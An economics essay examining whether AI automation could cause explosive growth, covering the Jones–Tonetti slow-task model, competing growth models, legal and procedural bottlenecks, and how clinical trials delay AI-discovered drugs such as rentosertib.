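The fast simulation has changed more between drafts than the slow one. The last growth rate marked on the slow chart went from 2.9% in March to 3.0% in slides that Jones presented in May 2026. On the fast chart, the growth rates went from 4.2%, 6.1% and 9.6% to 4.7%, 7.3% and 13.0%, and the last income marked went from 7.4 to 23.5 times the old trend. When growth leads to faster growth, small changes in the assumptions have large effects a few decades later.

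The slow simulation is fragile in another way. For the in-between case, Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (growth in people's own productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one and explodes if Φ is above one. The fuller calculation gives a Φ of 2.06 for the computer simulation and 0.95 for the historical one. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though only after a very long time. At 0.90, it would settle at 9%. An automation rate of 1.8% instead of 1.7% would push Φ above one under the approximate formula.

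No measure of past automation could be precise enough to show whether growth would explode in the very long run. The prediction of a slow start is more certain, because growth changes only gradually for any Φ near one.

### How reliable the numbers are

Jones and Tonetti support their σ of 0.3 with studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Gechert and colleagues survey such studies and find an average of 0.3. Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ because capital should replace labour more easily than one task replaces another. When labour becomes expensive, firms can switch tasks to machines as well as change how much they use of each task.

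The argument is reasonable and makes a σ above one unlikely, but it doesn't show that σ is 0.3. An upper limit of 0.7 also allows a σ of 0.6. If σ were 0.7, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 158% instead of the 19% implied by 0.3, even with the displaced workers idle. The falling income share of computers likewise suggests that σ is below one but doesn't show how far below.

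All these estimates also come from periods in which prices changed far less than they would if cognitive work became almost free. σ might then rise if people found substitutes that nobody had looked for before, or fall if they ran out of uses for the cheap work. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), which also disputes the assumed speed of automation, the paper used a σ of 0.2 by July 2026. A lower σ should weaken the feedback, yet the fast simulation had become faster, so something else in the calculation had probably changed too.

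The measure of past automation seems a weaker foundation than σ. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it for a list of 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did in various years, and took a simple average.

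The instructions Jones and Tonetti gave the chatbot could bias the results. They tell it not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised, such as painting car bodies. This is sensible because a list without such tasks would miss past automation, but it could also lead the chatbot to list too many of them, which would make automation look faster than it was. The instructions for car making also tell the chatbot to consider what fraction of farms had automated a task, apparently a leftover from the version for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random errors but not a bias that affects every run.

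The paper's own checks show that its results depend heavily on this measure. If the true automation rate was half what the chatbot reported, the machines' estimated advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and baseline growth rises from −0.1% to 1.1%, which is nearly all of TFP growth. In software, people would have improved faster than machines. The March draft gives no figure for the growth lost by freezing automation in this case, but capital's share of income is at most 42%, so the guaranteed loss would be at most about 0.04 points a year (42% of 0.1).

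This result depends less on σ. With σ at 0.1, the economy would still have lost at least 57% of its TFP growth. With σ at 0.5, it would have lost 134%, which means productivity would have fallen.

The claim that automation produced most of past growth depends on the chatbot's rate being roughly right, and no independent measurement supports that rate yet. The basic argument about slow tasks holds without that rate, because it follows from an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) below one.

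Jones also now works for Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject. He has been a paid employee there, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his journal essay on AI and growth. He started after the March draft and before the November version.

### Slow tasks and slow procedures

The slow tasks in these models are any tasks left to people, for whatever reason. Jones and Tonetti do not measure procedures specifically. Their examples of work that may stay human for decades are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Machines cannot yet do some of these tasks, and people may prefer a human for others. None of the examples is a procedural requirement such as a permit,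 a drug trial or a legally required signature.

The model can represent a legal requirement that a person do something as a task in which machines have zero productivity, however capable they become. In the model, workers can move into a slow task and raise its output, and firms automate the task once that is cheaper. But a licensing board with a fixed number of posts does not grow when accountants lose their jobs, and a rule that requires a doctor's signature stays in force when software becomes cheaper than doctors. Procedures could therefore restrain growth more than the model's slow tasks do, although a legislature can repeal them.

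Waiting fits the model much less well. A long drug trial may not use much labour, and the model has no delays between having an idea and using it. A task's importance in the model also depends on its share of costs. Reviewing drug applications costs a tiny fraction of GDP, so by the formula even an infinitely productive reviewer would add almost nothing to output. That would be a fair estimate if the price of a review rose with demand, because its share of costs would then reflect how scarce reviews were. But when a regulator is short of capacity, applicants wait in a queue rather than pay more, and most of the loss is the value of medicines that patients receive late. Spending on reviews does not include that loss, so a procedure's share of spending can be a very poor guide to how much it holds back.

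## Under what conditions does growth explode despite slow tasks?

Growth explodes in the Jones–Tonetti model if machines take over every task, and other standard growth models give much the same result. Production needs both machines and people. Output can pay for more machines but hardly affects the number of people, so each new machine has fewer people to work with and adds less than the one before. If AI and robots can do the people's work, output can pay for more workers as well as more machines. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* adds that if digital workers are cheap, a disproportionate share of extra income goes into them, and the effective workforce could grow by double-digit percentages a year.

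Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives a short formula for an economy in which machines do everything:

growth = s × q − δ

The growth rate is sq − δ, where s is the share of output that people invest, q is what a dollar's worth of machinery produces in a year, and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. If people invest 56% of output, a dollar's worth of machinery produces 50 cents a year, and a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18% a year. This requires no new inventions. These numbers come from a simulation by the economists Korinek and Suh. An investment rate of 56% is very high. At 25%, and with only 5% of machinery wearing out each year, a dollar's worth of machinery would have to produce 92 cents a year to give the same growth.

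If machines also do research, growth can keep speeding up, but Trammell and Korinek, who review the models, find this effect less dependable. They conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would hasten that rise but might not cause it by itself.

### How much work could people keep?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set out the case for explosive growth, along with nine objections, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Their first argument uses the equation Y = A × K^β, where Y is output, K is everything that output can buy, which now includes digital workers, and A is technology, which improves with research spending. Ideas get harder to find, so they use an estimate that implies doubling research spending eventually raises A by about 25% (2^0.32). If β is one, doubling K doubles output and the extra research raises it by another quarter,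 so output rises to about 2.5 times its original level. K can then double again sooner. Growth accelerates without limit if β is above 0.68, because β + 0.32 is then more than one.

β is approximately the share of costs that goes to things output can buy. In American private business, capital's share is about 42%, and 0.42 + 0.32 is well below the threshold of one, which is consistent with growth not having exploded. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) were one, people could keep tasks worth up to roughly 32% of costs and growth would still explode. If σ is below one, the Baumol effect eventually pushes people's share of costs past 32%, however small it was at first. So growth can explode permanently only if σ is at least one or human tasks keep disappearing.

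The second argument doesn't need any new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, output would grow by more than 30% a year as long as people invested at least 20% of it. The estimate for the brain could be ten times too low, in which case explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, though hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu put an industrial welding robot at about $100,000, and if every digital worker needed one, people would have to invest about 83% of output under their formula.

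In Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument, machines never take over some tasks. If σ is 0.5, people keep 10% of tasks, and the economy moves all its labour and other resources into those tasks, output rises 100-fold. Even if this gain happened only once, growth would be explosive unless the gain took much longer than about a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu think σ would have to be below about a third to prevent very large gains. They doubt that it is so low, because estimates from studies of how easily capital replaces labour range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper limit for σ and prefer 0.3. Much of the disagreement about slow tasks is about the value of σ, which nobody has measured directly.

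### Regulation as an objection

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation of AI training and use is unlikely to block explosive growth. Governments would have to keep their restrictions in force across much of the world for decades, while AI became cheaper to train and the income lost to them grew. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also note that England once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up.

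This is better evidence about rules that keep a technology from rivals than about procedures. A smuggled loom works as well as a legal one, but a hospital can't prescribe an unapproved drug, and a bank won't lend against a building without a permit. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly ask whether governments could introduce new restrictions and keep them, but most procedural bottlenecks are already law and stay in place unless somebody repeals them.

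Their argument about incentives does apply to procedures. If other countries drop a rule and become several times richer, a country that keeps it forgoes a lot of income. They also point out that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable ones, so automating 1% of tasks each year would produce slow growth at first and very fast growth at the end. By the same reasoning, the gain from repealing a compulsory human step should increase as machines take over the work around it.

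Erdil and Besiroglu give more weight to human supervision when they discuss AI that people cannot fully trust. If people had to keep a quarter of all tasks and σ were about a third, they think it quite plausible that growth would not explode. Their own formula gives an eightfold rise in output under those assumptions. At 30% growth a year, output would rise that much in eight years, so supervision would prevent explosive growth only if the gains arrived more slowly. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

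### Models that add bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole loop in which investment pays for computing power and research, which let AI do more tasks. Automating those tasks raises output, and some of the output goes back into AI. The model has several brakes on growth, including slow tasks, limits on energy and the cost of expanding capital quickly.

In the model used in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth took off more easily than the model's makers expected. It can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passing 30% growth requires automating around 50 to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions: AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how much AI would ever be able to do, and workers who lost their tasks could not move to others. Growth still reached 12%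 a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it exploded around the point of full automation.

None of GATE's three frictions is a law, a permit or a required signature, and Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model does not explicitly cover the spread of technology through the economy. It also assumes a benevolent planner who decides how much to invest in what, without waiting for approvals such as zoning permission. GATE is therefore good evidence that ordinary economic frictions need not prevent very fast growth, but it barely tests procedural ones. It also uses a default σ of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

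Potlogea and Ho don't believe their model's near-term numbers. The default run predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. In that run, the world also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. One of several possible reasons they give for the gap is that investors expect regulation to hold back the use of AI.

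In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at a task as the economy produces more of it and collects more data. With a fixed amount of capital, the last human tasks disappear very slowly because people remain cheaper than machines at them. If the economy can build more capital, growth explodes at a finite date even when tasks are strongly complementary. This is a strong argument that slow tasks in general don't prevent explosive growth, but it assumes that firms are free to use a machine as soon as it is cheaper. More data about a task doesn't let firms automate it if the law reserves it for people.

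*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a set of sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better technology speeds up research, and in the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simple simulation, machines take over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

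Bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as machines take over tasks fast enough. A task that people must always do fails that condition, so it matters a great deal where such tasks are. Procedures in medicine or construction would weaken the economic loop by holding down output, but they would not affect the technological loop. An earlier presentation of the model, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), opens with a quotation to the effect that regulation could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but automating AI research would be enough to start the feedback. AI capabilities would then take off first, and economic growth would take off later if the economy's procedures allowed it.

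### If 5% of costs have to stay human

Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth and found its forecast implausible. According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, he argued that as technologies improve, people struggle more with whatever those technologies don't do. The ceiling formula of the Jones–Tonetti model can quantify this effect.

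Suppose that compulsory human steps make up 5% of the economy's costs and their output never rises, while everything else becomes infinitely productive. Total output can then rise at most 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3, and 20-fold if σ is 0.5. These limits are severe compared with an explosion, but they leave room for a burst of very fast growth. At 2% growth a year, the economy would take 65 years to reach the lower limit. At 20% a year, it would take seven years to reach the lower limit and sixteen to reach the higher one.

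In practice, growth would slow well before the economy reached the ceiling. The table shows what happens if the output of everything else rises by 30% a year instead of immediately becoming infinite.

| Year | Growth that year (σ = 0.3) | Output compared with the start | Growth that year (σ = 0.5) | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 1.3 times | 28% | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 20% | 2.4 times | 26% | 2.6 times |
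| 8 | 4% | 3.4 times | 21% | 6.0 times |
| 15 | 0.1% | 3.6 times | 8% | 14.6 times |

With σ at 0.3, growth stays above 10% for six years but has almost stopped by year 15. In the first year the two columns are practically the same, and an observer could easily take either for the start of an explosion. Prices would be a better sign, because by year four, with σ at 0.3, the compulsory steps would already take 38% of all spending, up from 5%.

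These ceilings again assume that displaced workers stay idle. If labour earns 60% of income and all of it moves into the compulsory steps, twelve times as many people do them. When everything else is unlimited, output is proportional to what the compulsory steps produce, so both ceilings also rise twelvefold, the lower to about 43 times the original output and the higher to 240 times. Everybody would then work as an inspector, a signatory or in some other legally required role, and many would need licences they don't have. But moving just one worker in twelve would double the number of people in the compulsory steps, and so double both ceilings.

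The ceiling disappears if σ is one. Latham-Proença assumes that it is, and names regulation as one reason people might keep some tasks. Growth reaches 18% a year if machines take over all the tasks people now do, 12.1% if they take over three quarters, and 7.7% if they take over half. By the same formula, reserving 5% of today's human tasks for people would reduce growth only to 16.7%. So the same small set of compulsory steps can slow growth slightly or stop it within fifteen years, depending on σ.

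### Steps that take calendar time

Moving people into the compulsory steps raises the ceiling only where those steps lack capacity. It doesn't shorten fixed delays, such as the years a drug trial must follow its patients.

The ceiling formula applies when some kind of work is in short supply, so it doesn't describe such a delay well. As in the Nelson–Phelps model, explosive growth at the technological frontier would still reach users, but later.

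Delays reduce growth more when they hold up the reinvestment of output in new machines. If every new machine in Latham-Proença's economy with 18% growth had to wait two years for a permit before starting work, growth would fall to 12% a year. A five-year wait would cut it to about 8%. Growth falls because it depends on machines bought years earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu report only a minor reduction when investment in digital workers takes effect over a few years, which seems too optimistic for this economy. Still, 8% is four times the usual American rate, and permit delays alone would have to last several decades to keep growth near 2%.

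### Work that growth can do without

Some compulsory steps may not matter much for growth, even if they can never be automated. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or its value. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics and science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He thinks crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of courts might be supplementary.

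Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that enough computing power can do any task. The economy then eventually automates all bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work to people because computers are more useful elsewhere. Output ends up growing in line with computing power, or somewhat faster if computers also do science. If computing power grew 20% a year, and ideas were as hard to find as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, output would grow by about 26%. Growth does not explode because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas in Erdil and Besiroglu's model higher output buys more computers.

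A step that the law reserves for people breaks Restrepo's assumption, since no amount of computing power can do it. Whether that limits growth depends on whether the work is a bottleneck or supplementary. A procedure should be classified by what has to wait for it. Growth can continue even if only a person may officiate at weddings. It's harder to agree that courts are supplementary. Few people want more judgments for their own sake, but a power station may be unable to open until a judge has dismissed the case against it. The judge's work is then part of producing energy, which is on Restrepo's list of bottlenecks.

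Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out what happens when machines can never do some of the bottleneck work. Bara has physical tasks in mind, but the same equations apply to legally reserved tasks. If such tasks have a weight of 5% and people do no more of them each year, output grows at 95% of the growth rate of computing power. Growth stays this fast only because Bara, like Latham-Proença, sets σ to one, so the reserved tasks become ever more valuable but never take more than 5% of spending. With σ at 0.3, the same tasks would bring back the 3.6-fold ceiling.

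### What the two sides disagree about

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises the Jones–Tonetti simulations for containing little that is specific to AI. Coey makes five suggestions:

- Firms would aim research at whichever tasks were holding them back, whereas in the model new ideas help with all tasks at once.
- AI could improve AI directly, which the model cannot show because it does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas.
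- The past three to five years may have changed relationships that the model estimates from more than 40 years of data.
- Investment could build up a stock of digital workers alongside human ones.
- Machines might help people with bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them.

Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them. Most of these points concern how quickly machines get better at human work. Such improvement would not directly help with a compulsory step, because the machine's legal productivity there is zero however good it is. The last point does apply to procedures, since a law may require an engineer to approve the drawings but seldom requires the engineer to work slowly. If AI let people get through ten times as many compulsory steps, the 3.6-fold ceiling would rise to 36-fold. Research aimed at bottlenecks could also help by producing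 better tools for reviewers, though firms might find it cheaper to lobby for a change in the rule.

The timing of robots is a separate disagreement. Someone who expects robots to match human workers by about 2030 could accept the equations of the Jones–Tonetti model and still forecast an explosion by assuming a much faster rate of automation. Besiroglu argues in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that accelerations on this scale have precedents, since growth became much faster after the spread of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. But these precedents are weak evidence about whether the next acceleration would take five years or fifty.

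Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard theory keeps growth below 10%. They show that an ordinary undergraduate model, with harmless-looking numbers, produces an AI explosion. Their doubts are about the next 10 to 15 years, and they list five assumptions that all have to hold for double-digit growth:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and not on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
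3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

Explosive growth does not seem to require all five assumptions. In Latham-Proença's formula, growth reaches 18% without any new technology, so the fifth assumption is unnecessary if machines can do all the work and people invest enough. The second fails in the 5% example, yet growth stays above 10% for six years. The five are better read as conditions for growth that stays in double digits. They are not independent, so the chance that all five hold is not the product of their separate chances, which would be 17% if each were 70%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that many objections to explosive growth depend on the same σ, so those objections tend to succeed or fail together.

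Procedures matter mainly for the first two assumptions. The first depends on whether machines can do the work, whether firms choose to use them and whether the law allows it. Only the legal question is wholly about procedures. The second covers both compulsory human steps and work that people prefer a person to do. Weak demand and cyber attacks would remain limits even if every permit were instant. The fifth assumption depends on whether research itself has to go through human procedures.

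Latham-Proença separates forecasters who doubt that automation will be complete or quick from those who accept full automation but expect machines to be expensive or investment to stay low. Procedures can support the first view by reserving tasks for people, and the second by delaying new factories and power stations. The disagreement about the speed of automation should shrink as robots and AI systems either do the remaining work or fail to, but better machines won't settle the disagreement about procedures. The most useful evidence on procedures comes from industries where AI already does the technical part well but procedures still delay the product.

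## Do clinical trials and drug approval hold back medicines found with AI?

Companies already use AI to choose biological targets and design drug molecules, but they still have to test each new drug on people before they can sell it. Phase I trials test safety and dosing in a few dozen people. Phase II trials test for signs that the drug works in a few hundred patients, and Phase III trials usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. The company then sends the results to a regulator, which in the United States is the FDA.

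*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the length and success rate of each stage using data from 2000 to 2018. Stages often overlap, so the table counts each one only until the next starts.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Share of drugs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | 68% |
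| Phase I | 17 | 60% |
| Phase II | 27 | 36% |
| Phase III | 26 | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 | 88% |

The whole path takes 117 months, or almost ten years. Human trials take up about 60% of that time, the laboratory and animal work before them just over a quarter, and the FDA's review 14%. If AI made all the laboratory and animal work instant, it would save 31 months, while halving the trials would save 35.

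Other estimates of the time from the first human tests to approval vary, but the review is a small part of all of them. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) covers 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median time was 7.0 years for drugs in at least one of the FDA's expedited programmes and 8.3 years for the rest, close to the 7.2 years implied by the table. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a longer average of 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020, of which the regulatory process took 1.3 years.

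The median FDA review time fell from 26.6 months before late 1992 to 9.9 months in the decade from 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

Most candidates also fail long before the FDA decides on them. Of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, about 60 reach Phase II, 22 reach Phase III, 14 reach an application, and 12 or 13 are approved. So Cowen's claim that the rate of approval is the constraint seems wrong if he means the FDA's reviewers, but more plausible if he means the evidence the FDA requires, which largely determines how big and how long the trials must be.

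### Finding patients and watching them

A trial's length depends mainly on how long it takes to recruit patients and how long it takes to see what happens to them. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* (Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues, 2022) found that the median length of company-funded Phase III trials rose from 22 months for those that finished in 2008–2011 to 28 months for those that finished in 2016–2019. Recruitment time rose from 13 months to 18. Only about a tenth of the trials had usable recruitment dates, so the figures for recruitment and total length don't cover exactly the same trials. But recruitment probably takes more than half of a typical late-stage trial.

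The typical hospital or clinic in these trials enrolled only six patients. Brøgger-Mikkelsen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 22% of sites enrolled nobody. They blame busy staff, inexperience and slow approvals, among other things, and note that trials now look for more narrowly defined groups of patients. Faster ethics approval would reduce a procedural delay but would not fix a shortage of suitable patients.

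Companies also spend time between trials analysing results and preparing the next study. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that overall development took as long as at any point in the past decade. The use of AI in drug discovery has not yet shortened development times across the industry.

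AI could speed up the trials themselves. Formation Bio, the drug developer whose approval figures appeared earlier, claims it can cut the length of a trial by up to half (Perrigo 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*). It uses AI for recruitment, regulatory filings and analysis, and does not change the treatment period. The company is describing its own product, but the claim is believable because recruitment takes up so much of a trial.

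### Could better drugs bring trials down to a year?

Dario Amodei suggested that better-designed drugs could bring trials down to one year in a February 2026 interview with Patel, who had remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials cheaper and more plentiful, thinks this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. The chance of success depends on the drug, but speed depends on recruitment, regulation and how long it takes to see whether treatment has helped with a given disease, so a company could be certain that its drug works and still need years to prove it.

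A higher success rate would be valuable even if trials took as long as they do now. If the success rate in Phase II doubled to 72%, the 100 drugs that entered Phase I would lead to 25 approvals instead of 12 or 13. Better drugs would therefore increase the system's capacity without shortening the delay, although companies would have to run twice as many Phase III trials.

The evidence that AI raises trial success rates is mixed. Roland reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I 75% of the time over the latest three years, well above comparable programmes, but did no better than their peers in Phase II. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes a similar pattern in an earlier group of AI-discovered molecules, with success rates near 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. It also cites the objection that most of these drugs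 act on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely. If AI raised only the Phase I rate, from 60% to 75%, approvals would rise from about 12.5 to 15.6 per 100 drugs.

Some older evidence partly supports Amodei. In *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology*, cancer drugs developed for patients with a particular biological marker spent a median of 58.8 months in trials, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. The FDA took about six months to review either kind, so the time was saved in the trials. The lung cancer drug adagrasib, one of the rare-disease drugs covered in *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, went from its first trial to a marketing application in 2.9 years, compared with a median of 7.2 years. Drugs that suit their patients well can evidently move faster, but adagrasib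 still took almost three times as long as Amodei's one year.

### Osteoporosis

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can imitate it well by removing a rat's ovaries, and drugs that protect the rat's bones usually protect human bones too. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase III 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. More than 10 million Americans have the disease, yet Teslo counts only two drugs left in late-stage development.

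Teslo blames the trials, in which a company traditionally has to show that its drug prevents fractures. Fractures are rare and unpredictable even among people at high risk, so Phase III trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

A standard statistical formula shows why the trials are so large. Suppose that 1% of untreated patients break a hip each year, and that half the patients in the trial get a placebo. For an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual significance level, researchers need about this many fractures:

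fractures needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln r)²

Here r is the fracture rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. If the drug prevents 30% of fractures, r is 0.7 and the trial needs about 250 fractures, which would take about three years with 10,000 people. If the drug prevents 60%, the trial needs only 37 fractures, which would take just over six months with the same number of people.

Confidence in the drug changes none of these numbers, which supports Teslo. But doubling the drug's effect cuts the wait by about four fifths, so a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial are more closely linked than Teslo suggests. AI will shorten some trials if it designs much stronger drugs, not just more reliable ones.

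A short trial might still miss serious harm. The think tank IFP describes odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug that Merck developed over 12 years and tested on more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it after a safety analysis found a higher risk of stroke. The programme had cost about $1.6 billion in today's money.

The lack of new osteoporosis drugs probably has causes besides the cost of trials. IFP reports that fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture get any treatment for osteoporosis, and that doctors often prefer older, weaker drugs. Companies may therefore doubt that a new drug would sell. The cost of trials could also partly explain the high success rate, since companies are unlikely to spend $1 billion testing a drug that looks doubtful.

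Broader evidence suggests that long trials discourage research. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. About 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on early markers instead of waiting for outcomes such as survival, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. A patent keeps running while a drug is in trials, so a shorter trial leaves more years of protected sales. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise research investment by 7 to 23%.

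Blood cancers and solid tumours differ in other ways, so trial length may not explain all of the 112%. But even the low estimate matters for growth, because a delay that reduces investment in research slows technological progress. AI-designed drugs would then be concentrated in diseases where results come quickly, and Teslo expects ageing to be among the neglected areas.

### Replacing a slow outcome with an early marker

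A surrogate endpoint is an early marker that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, the obvious candidate is bone density, which doctors have measured routinely since the 1980s. Researchers still took 12 years to get the FDA to accept it as a general substitute for fractures.

They had good reason to check, because in an earlier trial fluoride had made bones denser without reducing fractures. Later research showed that fluoride changed bone's chemistry and made it more brittle. A surrogate marker is useful only if a treatment that improves it also improves the outcome, and a correlation between the two in untreated patients doesn't establish that.

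In 2013 a group of academics started a project called SABRE to test properly whether bone density could stand in for fractures in drug trials. According to UCSF, where one of the project's leaders works, they collected data from 52 randomised trials, run by about 15 companies, with 160,000 patients. They compared how much each treatment had raised bone density with how much it had reduced fractures. For spine fractures and for other fractures, at least one measure of density explained more than 65% of the variation between trials, which is a common threshold for a strong surrogate.

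The researchers needed no new patients or experiments, but IFP reports that gathering and analysing the data took until 2018. Companies had sold or licensed some of the drugs, so the team had to track down the datasets and negotiate legal terms for each transfer. The project had only about $2 million over more than a decade, less than 1% of the cost of one large fracture trial. Drug companies had little reason to pay more, because competitors can use a surrogate for free once the FDA accepts it.

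The FDA's process took another seven years. The researchers submitted a letter of intent in 2018, then a detailed plan, then the full evidence. The FDA promised a decision by January 2025 and made it that December. Five months earlier, it had allowed one company to use bone density in its Phase III trial, outside the process meant to settle the question for all companies.

IFP estimates that trials using bone density could enrol 500 to 1,000 patients, cost less than $100 million and take under 18 months. The 18-month estimate now looks too optimistic. The marker that FDA (2025) describes is the change in hip density after 24 months, so a trial that uses it has to follow each patient for two years. The main benefit is that the number of patients could fall by 90% or more.

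AI could help find new surrogates and combine old datasets, but someone first has to observe the slow outcome that a surrogate is meant to predict. The case for using bone density as a surrogate rested on dozens of trials that had already counted fractures. For a disease without such trials, IFP thinks validating a newly discovered marker could take several decades under the current system.

### Rentosertib

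Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target, the protein TNIK, and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the company takes 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate ready for preclinical testing, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. By these figures, AI saves the company one to three years per drug.

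Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019. In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. The result was encouraging, but the groups were small and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

The trade magazine GEN had reported the main results by December 2024. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* describes how Insilico then skipped a further Phase II trial in China and went straight to Phase III. The company still did not expect to enrol the first Phase III patient until September 2026. That wait of about 21 months after the results is longer than Insilico usually takes to design a drug.

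Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's expected dates for the rest of the process.

| Remaining step | Expected end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites | November 2028 | 26 months |
| Follow the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 months |
| Produce the first results | December 2029 | 1 month |
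| Prepare the application | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Regulator's review | September 2030 | 6 months |

If everything goes to plan, approval will come almost 11 years after Insilico found the target. At least half of the patients diagnosed when the trial began will have died by then. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, said that once the company has a drug candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

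Recruitment is by far the longest of the remaining steps. The plan implies that each site will enrol about one patient every four months. If 200 sites instead of 50 recruited at that rate, enrolment would take six or seven months, and approval could come in early 2029. Adding sites would cost more, and they might compete for the same patients, but it would still save about as much time as AI saved in discovery.

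### How much of the delay is biology?

Little of the delay for rentosertib is time spent waiting for the drug to act. Patients take it for 12 weeks in Phase IIa and 52 weeks in Phase III. Those 64 weeks are about a ninth of the 11 years between finding the target and the expected approval. Phase I and the animal tests also involve some waiting, but most of the 11 years goes on laboratory work, recruitment, preparation and review.

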